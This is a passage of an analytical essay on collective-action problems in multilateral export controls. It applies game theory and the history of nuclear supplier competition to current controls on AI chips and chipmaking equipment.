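# Collective-action problems in multilateral export controls: lessons from nuclear non-proliferation for chips and AI hardware

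## How export controls work and who coordinates them

An export control is a law that requires a firm to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments use these laws to keep rivals, and countries that want weapons of mass destruction, from buying what they cannot easily make. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Countries that sell reactors and nuclear fuel have coordinated their conditions of sale since the 1970s. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted Chinese purchases of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them.

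Few technologies come from only one country, so a country acting alone has difficulty withholding them. If four countries make a certain pump and three refuse to sell it, the buyer goes to the fourth, which gains a customer and still benefits from any security that the other three provide by refusing. Suppliers, meaning states whose firms can provide the item, therefore try to agree on what to withhold and from whom, working through a handful of informal bodies with little or no staff. The effectiveness of these bodies depends on day-to-day licensing, which each country still handles itself.

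### One sale from start to finish

A German firm that receives an order for vacuum pumps from a manufacturer outside the European Union (EU) begins by checking the control list, Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation. The pumps are dual-use items because both ordinary factories and plants that make bomb material need them. Entries on such lists depend on technical details. Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* gives the example of radiation-shielding windows, which could be used in a nuclear weapons laboratory or a civilian one. The entry for these windows includes extra criteria so that officials control only the advanced kinds. Similarly, a pump that falls short of the threshold in its entry generally needs no licence.

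If the pumps meet the threshold, the authorisation the firm needs depends on the destination. The firm can use a standing EU authorisation for many sales to ten friendly countries, including Japan and the United States. For most other destinations it applies to its national authority, usually for an individual licence, which covers one end user for up to two years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's own summary of the law. The application must identify the buyer, the country and the intended use. American applications are similar. According to the National Law Review, a typical application to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, includes technical specifications, quantities and values, the buyer's ownership and a statement of end use, often with a signed certificate.

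Officials then decide whether to believe the application. Under the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the 48 governments that agree common rules for nuclear exports, they consider whether the goods suit the declared use and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine procurement. They also look at the buyer's government, because weak export controls there make diversion easier, meaning the movement of a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user or use. In the United States, BIS rules require licensing officers to weigh the reliability of every party to the deal and any intelligence on them, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the case. Before deciding, officials can also request a check on the recipient or an assurance from the recipient's government. But Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that limited consultation and poor information-sharing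 undermined the other departments' reviews.

Once it has the licence, the firm ships the pumps, and it must keep records of the sale for five years. The supplier country still has an interest in the goods after delivery, because the buyer might resell them. For specifically nuclear goods, NSG members require any re-export to meet the conditions of the original sale, and they may also require their consent. The United States goes further and claims jurisdiction over the resale of American goods wherever they are. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979) explained that a French company wanting to resell an item bought under an American licence had to apply to Washington again, just as an American firm would. The US foreign direct product rule extends the claim to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology, software or tools.

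Control lists don't cover items that nobody thought to include. Iraq exploited this gap in the 1980s. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, much of its secret nuclear programme relied on dual-use items that the nuclear suppliers' guidelines did not then cover, and Iraq used them to build at home what it could not buy. Suppliers responded with a longer list in 1992 and later with catch-all rules, which let a government stop the export of an unlisted item if it has reason to think the buyer will use it for a weapon. Members of the missile suppliers' body made such rules compulsory for themselves in 2003, and the NSG adopted its version in 2004. EU law has one catch-all for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and another for military use in countries under an arms embargo.

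An exporter can tell whether a pump is on a control list by reading its data sheet. Applying a catch-all rule requires someone to know enough about the buyer to tell whether the pump is bound for a weapons plant, and governments differ in what they know and how hard they look. The United States has also extended catch-all rules well beyond weapons. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) describes how BIS began in October 2022 to require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items if they would help to produce advanced chips. BIS defined these as logic chips at or below 16 nanometres, working memory at or below 18 nanometres and storage chips of 128 layers or more. The numbers are labels for successive generations of manufacturing, with newer generations having smaller nanometre figures or, for storage,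 more layers. BIS has since revised the definition twice.

Most licence applications succeed. The European Commission (2026), in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, valued authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3% of the EU's goods exports. Member states granted 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 denials, about one for every 38 licences granted. The denied sales came to 0.01% of exports by value. China was the largest destination, with a quarter of the value of individual and general authorisations, so a licence requirement does not amount to an embargo. These figures understate the effect of the rules, since a firm that expects a refusal may never apply.

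### The bodies that agree the lists

One supplier's refusal achieves little if the buyer can place the same order with another. Reitmann calls this shopping around, and preventing it is the practical reason for suppliers to coordinate. They set up each coordinating body in response to a specific problem. The United States, Britain and France conceived CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, after the Second World War, and the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic bomb sped up its creation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material but doesn't define the phrase, so fifteen suppliers began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to work out what it covered, forming the Zangger Committee. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) followed India's nuclear test of 1974.

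The Australia Group dates from the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq had used chemical weapons and bought much of the material for them from the international chemical industry. Several governments introduced licensing at the same time but with different rules, and buyers began to exploit the differences, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. Australia then proposed that the licensing countries meet and harmonise their rules. The seven largest Western industrial economies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of rockets and drones that could carry nuclear weapons. CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over its subject matter two years later, with Russia among the founders.

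| Body | Founded | Members | Subject | Decision rule | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949; at work from January 1950, closed March 1994 | 17 at its close | Arms, nuclear items and dual-use goods bound for communist countries | Unanimity, on the lists and on each exception to them | No |
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | 39 | Nuclear material and equipment covered by the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Consensus | No |
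| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear items, and dual-use items of nuclear value | Consensus | No |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Consensus | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones, their parts and technology | Consensus | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers | Consensus | No; a political commitment only |

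The last two columns matter most, and they hardly vary. Every member has to agree before a list changes, and no member breaks international law by ignoring it. A list acquires legal force only when a member writes it into its own law, as the EU does for its 27 states through Annex I. Exporters can then be penalised, and EU countries imposed 144 penalties for export control offences in 2024. The regimes do not hold governments to account in this way. The NSG does not check whether its members apply the guidelines, and the MTCR has no provisions for verification. At its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group (2026) repeated that participants keep sovereign control over licensing and judge the risks for themselves.

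Members agree on the control lists together, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Two governments can therefore receive the same order from the same buyer and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule. The bodies try to narrow this gap by circulating refusals. If one NSG member has denied an item to a particular recipient, another member that receives the same request should consult it first. The MTCR has a similar practice, called a "no-undercut" policy. Consultation does not give the first member a veto, so the second can still approve the sale.

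CoCom was the exception because any member could veto another member's sale. Its embargo list named goods that members could not sell to communist countries without the others' permission. National representatives met in Paris every week to consider requests, and approval had to be unanimous. In practice, the United States was nearly always the member that objected. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 1,087 requests in 1977, of which the committee rejected 31, and the United States had objected in 30 of those cases. American firms were nonetheless the largest source of requests, chiefly because they led the world in computers.

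The unanimity rule favoured the strictest member in CoCom but favours the most permissive one in its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. A deadlock over an exception in CoCom blocked the sale, whereas a deadlock over a new entry in Wassenaar keeps the item off the list. Wassenaar members also have no say over one another's individual sales. CoCom's veto had its own weaknesses. The committee had no treaty behind it, and a government could invoke its national interest and sell regardless, although one American official could recall only about a dozen such cases in thirty years. A larger weakness was that the committee saw only what members brought to it. In the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a note from the early 1980s that the agency later released, US officials judged reliance on voluntary reporting to be perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness.

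### Bomb material and the treaty's bargain

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material. There are two ways to do this, and both use technology that a civilian power industry may also want.

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in long series of centrifuges, which drive the heavier uranium-238 outward and leave the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. The step from reactor fuel to bomb material is smaller than it looks, because most of the separating work goes into the first few per cent. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its owners rearrange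 the centrifuges or feed the product through again.

Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant chops up the spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically extracts the plutonium, which can then be used in reactor fuel or in a weapon. India got the plutonium for its 1974 test this way. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons and so keeps the reaction going.

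Because the same plant can serve civilian or weapons purposes, suppliers have usually sold nuclear goods with conditions rather than refusing outright. The main condition is that the buyer accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check a country's accounts of its nuclear material against their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Safeguards make it likely that other governments will find out if a country seizes the material, possibly in time to act, but they cannot stop the seizure.

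Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must not supply nuclear material, or specially designed equipment, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The Zangger Committee (2026) keeps a list of these items, which it calls the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers inspection. This safeguards requirement covers only the supplied goods and the material produced from them, so a country outside the treaty could run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected plant of its own. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) closed that gap, at least formally, when they agreed in 1992 and 1993 to make full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply. Full-scope safeguards cover all nuclear material and facilities in the receiving country, whatever their origin.

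These rules rest on a bargain between the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and its other parties. The five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the parties able to supply it undertake to cooperate. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

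Because countries have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, those that want a power station can see suppliers' precautionary controls as a broken promise. Developing countries have long made this complaint about the NSG. The group replies that nearly all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is the suppliers' own account, and their meetings are confidential, but Reitmann notes that two United Nations reviews in 2022 contained no evidence of needless harm to peaceful trade.

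### Who makes an AI chip

There is no treaty right to chips and no inspectorate that counts them, but supplier countries can use the industry's unusual concentration to control exports.

American firms lead in designing AI chips. Nvidia is the largest seller, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other firms outside China that manufacture near the same level. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States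 supply almost all of this memory.

The foundries and memory makers depend in turn on a few toolmakers. The most critical tool is the lithography machine, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The next most advanced kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), shines light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. ASML dominates that market too, with Nikon of Japan as its only established rival. The machines that lay down thin films, etch them and inspect the result come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Germany also matters because ASML's machines depend on mirrors and lenses from the German firm Zeiss.

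Allen and Goldston cite an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross a border 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer. Half a dozen governments control the steps that are hardest to replace, far fewer than the NSG's 48 members, which might make agreement easier. But the established bodies fit the industry badly. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists cover electronics and computers, but Taiwan, where most of the leading AI chips are made, does not. The American controls of 2022 also went beyond anything on the multilateral lists. The United States imposed them alone and only later reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. Such a deal is a plurilateral control, meaning one that a few key suppliers agree on outside the large consensus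 bodies.

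## What kind of collective-action problem it is

Suppliers can end up selling an item to a buyer even when they all want the buyer to go without it. Mancur Olson explained this kind of failure in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) with an example from markets. Firms in a competitive industry all want a higher price, and they could get one if they all produced less. But each firm does best if only the others cut their output, so they all keep producing and the price falls. Olson concluded that a common interest does not by itself give any member of a group a reason to act on it.

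The difficulty arises because denial, meaning that the buyer goes without the item, is a public good. Olson defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. If a hostile government cannot get centrifuges, every supplier it might threaten is safer, including any that never refused an order. A supplier free-rides if it enjoys the security that others' restraint provides while continuing to sell.

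Groups sometimes overcome this problem. Olson's encyclopedia article *collective action* (2008) gives two conditions, either of which can be enough. The first is that the group is small. If two identical firms share a benefit, each gets half the return on its own effort and has good reason to bargain with the other, but in a group of ten each gets only a tenth. The second is a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member has contributed. The United States offered Russia such an incentive in the 1990s. According to Smith and Udis's *New Challenges to Arms Export Control* (2001), the promise of cooperation in space encouraged Russia to comply with the missile suppliers' rules.

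The governments that control AI chips should therefore benefit from being few. But small groups tend to share costs unevenly. Once the member with the most at stake has provided as much of the good as it wants, the others get that amount free and may see no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

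### When one seller is enough

A single supplier can defeat denial, because a buyer that needs one enrichment plant needs only one seller. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a weakest-link good, because the least careful contributor sets its level for everyone. Contributions to many other public goods add up, so one missing contribution lowers the total only slightly.

*Export controls, market structure and international coordination* (García-Alonso and Hartley, 2000) models dual-use controls on the assumption that the harm to suppliers depends on the best version of the item that any of them exports, and that quantity matters little. Its example is a computer powerful enough to simulate a nuclear explosion, which no number of weaker machines could replace. On this assumption, a country that exports an advanced machine does no further harm if another country already exports one just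 as good.

Laboratory evidence on weakest-link goods is fairly encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free-riding would be lowest where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and highest where only the largest contribution counts. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. A player who holds back in a weakest-link game lowers the benefit for everyone, including himself, and saves only his own contribution.

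A supplier that keeps selling when others restrict exports can gain much more than that, because it can also take the orders the others have refused. Trade lawyers and officials call this backfilling. Backfilling makes an export control resemble a price-fixing cartel. Olson observed that a firm outside a cartel can expand until it has captured the whole benefit of the higher price, so a cartel often needs every firm in the industry to take part. He made an exception for an outsider whose costs rise steeply as it produces more. Similarly, a supplier with little spare capacity can only weaken an export control to a limited extent.

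Smith and Udis combine the two ideas, describing arms export controls as a public good that, like a cartel, is vulnerable to cheating. They also point out that a government saves the cost of a weapon when it agrees not to build one, as in an arms control treaty, but loses a sale when it agrees not to export one.

### Three suppliers and one order

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how the value of denial changes the problem. Three suppliers can each make an item that a buyer wants. The order yields a profit of 9, split equally among the suppliers that sell. Denial is worth *b* to each supplier, but only if all three refrain from selling. One supplier's payoffs are as follows.

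| What the other two do | If it refrains | If it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | *b* | 9 |
| One sells | 0 | 4.5 |
| Both sell | 0 | 3 |

Suppose first that *b* = 12. A supplier whose rivals both refrain gets 12 by joining them and 9 by selling, so it refrains. If either rival sells, denial has already failed and refraining earns nothing, so the supplier sells too. Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that no supplier gains by changing course alone. Either all three refrain and get 12 each, or all three sell and get 3 each. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Every supplier prefers the first outcome, but refraining makes sense only if it is confident that the others will refrain too.

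If a supplier thinks each of its two rivals will independently refrain with the same probability, it should refrain only if that probability exceeds about 77%. The threshold would be 60% with one rival and about 84% with three. García-Alonso and Hartley similarly found that, in their model, each additional country with the technology makes joint restraint less likely. They also found that joint restraint can become unstable if one government thinks the other is sufficiently unlikely to care about security.

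Promises provide little of this confidence. Even a supplier that intends to sell has an incentive to promise restraint, since it earns 9 instead of 3 if the others refrain. García-Alonso and Hartley saw the practical procedures of the export control bodies as a partial remedy. Governments reveal which items worry them when they negotiate a control list, and they agree not to profit from one another's refusals when they adopt a no-undercut rule.

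Now let *b* = 5. If both rivals refrain, a supplier earns 9 by selling and 5 by refraining. If one or both rivals sell, selling still earns more, because refraining then earns 0. Each supplier therefore sells regardless of what it expects the others to do, and all three end up with 3 when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence that the others will refrain cannot solve it, because a supplier would still earn more by selling.

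Backfilling creates the dilemma here. If each supplier had captive customers and could never earn more than 3 from them, a supplier whose rivals refrained would get 5 by refraining and 3 by selling, so it would refrain as well. The same value of denial would then produce an assurance game. García-Alonso and Hartley also argue that if firms have captive markets, talks beforehand can help governments restrict exports together.

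More generally, the three suppliers face an assurance game if *b* is above 9 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is between 3 and 9. If *b* is below 3, they would rather all sell than all refrain, so they have no collective-action problem among themselves. The countries the buyer threatens may still have a serious one.

The lone seller in this example is not free-riding, because its sale ends denial for every supplier, including itself. A supplier can free-ride only if the others' refusals still deny the buyer part of what it wants. Suppose each supplier can fill only a third of the order, for a profit of 3, and each refusal secures a third of *b*. With *b* = 5, a supplier that sells while the others refrain gets 3 from its sales and about 3.3 from their restraint. That total of about 6.3 is more than the 5 it would get by refraining too. AI chips are closer to this case than enrichment plants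 are, because developers train large models on many thousands of chips at once, so a small leak leaves most of the shortage in place.

### What repetition can do

Suppliers face similar orders repeatedly, which can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the three suppliers with *b* = 5 agree to refrain until one of them sells, after which all three will sell permanently. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next period. A supplier with δ = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 next period as much as 9 now.

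Refraining for ever is worth 5/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 9 now and 3 in every later period, which is worth 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good if

5 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 3δ,

which means that δ must be at least 2/3. If the others take one further period to discover the cheating, the cheat collects 9 twice. The condition becomes 5 ≥ 9(1 − δ²) + 3δ², and δ must be at least √(2/3), or about 0.82. If the sale stays hidden for five further periods, the threshold rises to about 0.93.

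This is a simple case of the folk theorem in game theory. As *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (Martin, 1992) summarises it, cooperation can last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players value the future highly and their threats to retaliate are credible. Both conditions are harder for suppliers to meet than one would expect from the numbers.

The discount factor of 2/3 applies to the gap between orders, which may be much longer than a year. Few governments would discount next year's payoff by a third, but a government with an annual discount factor of 0.95 falls below 2/3 once orders come more than about eight years apart, or about four if cheating takes an extra period to discover. Repetition therefore helps less with reactors and enrichment plants, which countries buy rarely, than with goods they order every few months.

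To punish the cheat, the other two suppliers also have to sell the buyer the very item they wanted to keep from it. All three would gain by forgiving the cheat and returning to 5 each, so a would-be cheat may doubt that the punishment will last. Smith and Udis noted that a supplier can make its threats more credible by committing itself in advance, for instance to break off a relationship with the offender. They also warned that tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, works badly when neither can see clearly what the other did. García-Alonso and Hartley treated the export decision as a single choice because it is irreversible, since retaliation cannot get a dangerous technology back once it has reached an aggressive country.

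### A leader that cares more than the others

So far the three suppliers have had identical interests, but in practice one government often cares much more about denial than the others do. Martin calls the result a suasion game, in which one state does best by cooperating even though the others do not, and the others take advantage of this. She suggests that the United States was in this position in its Cold War alliance, where it contributed a disproportionate share of the resources.

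Suppose the order is still worth 9, but a leader values full denial at 20. It also values its own restraint at 4 even if the others sell, perhaps because its voters object to the trade. The other two suppliers value denial at only 2 each, so each does better by selling whether or not the other does. The leader can foresee this, and it refrains because it gets 4 by refraining and would get only 3 if all three sold. The leader ends up with 4, and the other two split the order and get 4.5 each.

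This leader cannot get the others to stop selling by threatening to sell too. They would not believe the threat, because carrying it out would reduce the leader's own payoff from 4 to 3. So the leader has to change what the others gain from selling.

Paying each follower 7 on condition that it refrains is just enough to make compliance a best reply. A follower that refrains alongside the others then gets 2 + 7 = 9, which equals what it could earn by selling alone, and any larger payment makes compliance strictly better. The leader pays out 14 and keeps 6, which is still more than 4. A penalty of 7 on any follower that sells gives the same incentive but divides the gains differently. Payments leave each follower with 9, twice what it had before, whereas an effective threat of penalties leaves each with 2 and the leader with the full 20. This gives a leader a reason to prefer penalties, which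 its allies have reason to resent.

The payments are worthwhile only while there are few followers. A third follower on the same terms would raise the total to 21, more than the leader gains from denial. In a repeated public-goods model by Stone and his co-authors, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leading state forms a broader coalition whose members commit to little. The American deal with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment looks more like the narrow kind.

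Martin's *Coercive cooperation*, a book on economic sanctions, argues that joint sanctions often come about because one interested state uses persuasion, threats and promises to bring in the others. This account of multilateral action is less flattering than the usual one, since some participants join under pressure. It also affects how long the cooperation is likely to last, because a follower that complies for a payment has no reason to continue when the payment stops.

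### When one supplier can act alone

A supplier does not need partners for its export controls to work if the buyer has no other source. Officials use the term "foreign availability" for the buyer's ability to get a comparable item from a supplier that does not restrict its export. Availability depends on the quality of the other supplier's item, how many it can deliver, and how soon. A foreign firm that makes ten machines a year is not much help to a buyer that needs two hundred.

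García-Alonso and Hartley's model gives a precise condition for acting alone. Suppose that an item comes in an advanced version of quality *H* and an ordinary one of quality *L*, and that a government gives security a weight of *s*. Let π(*H*, *L*) be its firm's profit from exporting the advanced version while a foreign rival exports the ordinary one. The government will hold the advanced version back if

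*s*(*H* − *L*) > π(*H*, *L*) − π(*L*, *L*).

A country that unilaterally withholds the advanced version of a product from export gains security but gives up extra profit. If a rival exporter already sells the advanced version, a situation known as foreign availability, holding back no longer improves security, but the country's firm still loses business.

The lithography market contains both situations. The Netherlands can withhold EUV machines by itself, but refusing to sell immersion DUV machines achieves much less if Japan lets Nikon sell them.

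A government with a monopoly can deny an item but may not want to. In the three-supplier example, a sole supplier would earn the whole profit of 9, so it would still sell if it valued denial at 5. A monopoly also may not last. Smith and Udis observed that restricting supply makes it more attractive for the buyer to build its own industry, which no agreement among foreign suppliers can prevent.

García-Alonso and Hartley also describe how restraint might spread without an agreement. Makers of cheaper, less advanced goods may prefer to keep their products different from the market leaders', because firms with similar products have to compete on price. If the leaders agree to export less advanced versions, these firms may lower their own quality to preserve the gap, even if their governments care nothing about security. This depends on those firms being content with the lower end of the market.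 A firm trying to catch up with the leaders would see their withdrawal as an opening.

### Free-riding and honest disagreement

A government that keeps selling may not be free-riding, because it may not think the buyer is dangerous. In the three-supplier example, a government that values denial at 5 would like everyone to refrain, but sells because it cannot rely on the others or because selling pays better. A government that values denial at 2 would rather have all three sell. Both sell, but if they were offered a ban that bound every supplier and that inspectors could verify, the first would sign it, since 5 is more than 3, and the second would refuse.

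Monitoring and enforcement help only with the first government, because they make promises reliable and the second government doesn't want to promise anything. Convincing evidence about the buyer might change its mind, or it might comply in return for a payment or under threat of a penalty.

CoCom's members disagreed in this way throughout the Cold War. Smith and Udis describe a recurrent dispute between the United States and its allies over whether the embargo should deny the Soviet Union military technology or weaken its economy more generally. European governments cooperated best when they themselves saw a serious Soviet threat. Lipson (1999) attributes CoCom's closure to several causes, including concern about national competitiveness, resentment of American dominance and a fear that the controls were holding back market reforms in former communist countries. This fear reflected a changed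 view of what the controls were for, which the United States shared.

The United States and its allies are similarly divided over the controls on China. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with the present American effort, argues that the United States has more at stake in the military rivalry with China than its partners do, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. The paper concludes that they agree only narrowly, and that this agreement depends on keeping the controls selective. If that is correct, better monitoring of allied exporters would not lead allies to control more items, because they have not agreed that the additional items are dangerous.

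It is often hard to tell whether a government that resists controls is free-riding or sincerely disagrees. A free-rider can avoid criticism by claiming not to see the threat, and economists have long recognised that people may understate the value of a public good to avoid paying for it. A government pressing for stricter controls may be tempted to dismiss a sincere objection as greed. Commercial interests can also influence what officials believe, so officials in a country with large sales to a buyer may find the evidence against that buyer unconvincing.

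Suppliers tightened their controls after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which suggests that some governments had underestimated the danger, although Smith and Udis note that the concern wore off. The tightening does not rule out earlier free-riding, because a shock that raises the value of denial from 5 to 12 also turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Is this the right diagnosis of nuclear controls?

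Ian Stewart, who used to assess exports for proliferation risk at the British Ministry of Defence, applies the theory to the whole history of nuclear trade in *International Nuclear Export Controls and Nonproliferation* (2021). He argues that a collective-action problem left nuclear export controls badly designed. In the 1940s, governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. The United States then launched Atoms for Peace, its 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, without an effective system of control. Suppliers began to compete, and they sold technology even when this was against the general interest. By the time the superpowers recognised that they both wanted to stop proliferation, vested interests and mistrust stood in the way of a better system.

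Stewart's findings suggest that suppliers were often in an assurance game. In *Key Takeaways from my PhD Research* (2021), he reports that states have usually been willing to give up a sale if it would clearly contribute to proliferation and they were confident that nobody else would fill the order. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have sold even with that confidence. He also found that suspicion of other suppliers hindered controls whether or not it was justified. Even unfounded suspicion is enough to make cooperation fail in an assurance game, because a supplier that expects the others to sell will sell too.

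If suppliers mainly lack assurance, they need to see one another's licensing decisions more than they need a way to punish cheats. Stewart recommends transparency, clear rules and building trust, but notes that no international body can confirm or dispel suspicions because governments, guarding their sovereignty, have declined to create one. He regards United Nations Security Council resolutions of the 2000s as an attempt to impose regulation from outside, and finds that they had limited effect because many states did not fully implement them.

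Competition between suppliers does not explain every weak control. In *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, Choi (2012) compared three sets of exports from the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed strongly for the attractive Indian market and relaxed their safeguards conditions. In South Korea, where competition was moderate, the United States persuaded Canada to agree on strict conditions and restrained France from supplying reprocessing technology. These two cases fit Stewart's account well enough. But the Soviet Union was also lax in North Korea, where it had almost no competition. Choi argues that the market was trivial and Soviet political influence seemed reliable, so nobody paid much attention to the risk.

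Three cases cannot establish that moderate competition is best, especially as they differed in other ways. For example, the United States had far more influence over South Korea than over India. The North Korean case is still hard to explain with a theory based on competition, because Moscow had no rivals and so no need to weaken its terms. It misjudged the danger or was indifferent to it, and an agreement among suppliers to stop undercutting one another would have made little difference.

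Stewart explains that *Atoms, Sometimes for Peace* (2021) is an archival history that uses collective action as a "loose framework" and was not meant to test a theory. It draws heavily on American, British and Canadian archives, which are good evidence of what those three governments suspected about their competitors but weaker evidence of why the competitors acted as they did. American officials could easily have recorded a sincere French or West German disagreement as commercial opportunism.

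His later work gives more weight to a single government, France. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses newly released documents to argue that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was incomplete when it was set up in the 1970s and became a working regime only in the 1990s, and he traces the delay to France. One country's resistance can still be part of a collective-action problem, but it calls more for a settlement with that country than for a general remedy against free-riding.

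The diagnosis therefore explains suppliers that feared proliferation but sold on weak terms anyway, and it fits the early competition for reactor sales best. It is less useful for disputes in which members want different things. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) argues that the group avoided geostrategic confrontation until the 1990s, and that rivalry among Russia, China, and the United States and its allies has since entered its deliberations, largely over the group's relationship with India. A government that opposes a decision because it would strengthen a rival's partner is seeking an advantage over other members, and would have the same motive even if every supplier kept its promises.

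## Competition among nuclear sellers

In the early reactor trade, the harder decision for suppliers was usually how much inspection to demand, not whether to sell, and buyers could compare suppliers' demands. Inspection burdens a buyer because it lets foreigners into its laboratories and makes a secret weapons programme riskier. A supplier could therefore make its offer more attractive by demanding less inspection, much as it could by lowering its price. Unlike a price cut, weaker inspection costs the selling firm nothing, and the danger falls on every country the buyer might one day threaten.

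### Atoms for Peace and the Indian market

The United States kept its atomic technology secret until 1953, but it could not stop other countries from selling theirs. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) traces the trade to the early 1950s, when Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build reactors. These countries had few qualms about exporting them because they expected the superpowers to deal with any spread of weapons, a nearly pure case of free-riding.

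In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered countries civilian nuclear help if they gave up the bomb. The Soviet Union soon started a similar programme. Gheorghe argues that both governments had failed to stop the nuclear trade and hoped to steer it by becoming sellers themselves. Their entry gave buyers two more suppliers.

India took advantage of the competition among suppliers. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, negotiated with France over a research reactor from 1951, and Indian officials told the other Western suppliers just enough about the talks to worry them. A British official feared that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain provided the design for India's first research reactor, on terms that gave India more control than the French had offered. That July, while the Americans were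 arranging a reactor of their own near Bombay, Bhabha visited Moscow. Indian officials later made sure Washington heard about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide.

The most important reactor was CIRUS, which Canada supplied to India, with American heavy water, under a deal completed in 1956. Stewart notes that it came without safeguards, partly because the governments agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspector had the right to check. American analysts acknowledged that India might have bought the heavy water elsewhere if it had not needed it so soon. A supplier that believes a buyer can go elsewhere has little reason to refuse a sale. An American firm also helped design India's reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a licence. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and used some of it in a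 nuclear explosion ten years later.

Competition only partly explains the missing safeguards. No international inspectorate existed yet, and Canada treated the reactor as development aid. But Choi argues that rivalry also weakened the suppliers' resolve, because a supplier that insists on strict terms alone risks a deadlock with the buyer while its competitors keep negotiating.

When India was seeking a power reactor, the United States organised the first meeting of nuclear suppliers to try to remove their fear of losing orders by insisting on inspections. The group became known as the Western Suppliers Group and met in the 1960s to coordinate safeguards policy. According to Stewart, it gave the participants a shared understanding of the risks but no common system of control. France in particular insisted on judging exports case by case. A member that insisted on full inspection therefore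 still could not rule out losing the order to France, whatever France intended.

### Reactors with a fuel cycle attached

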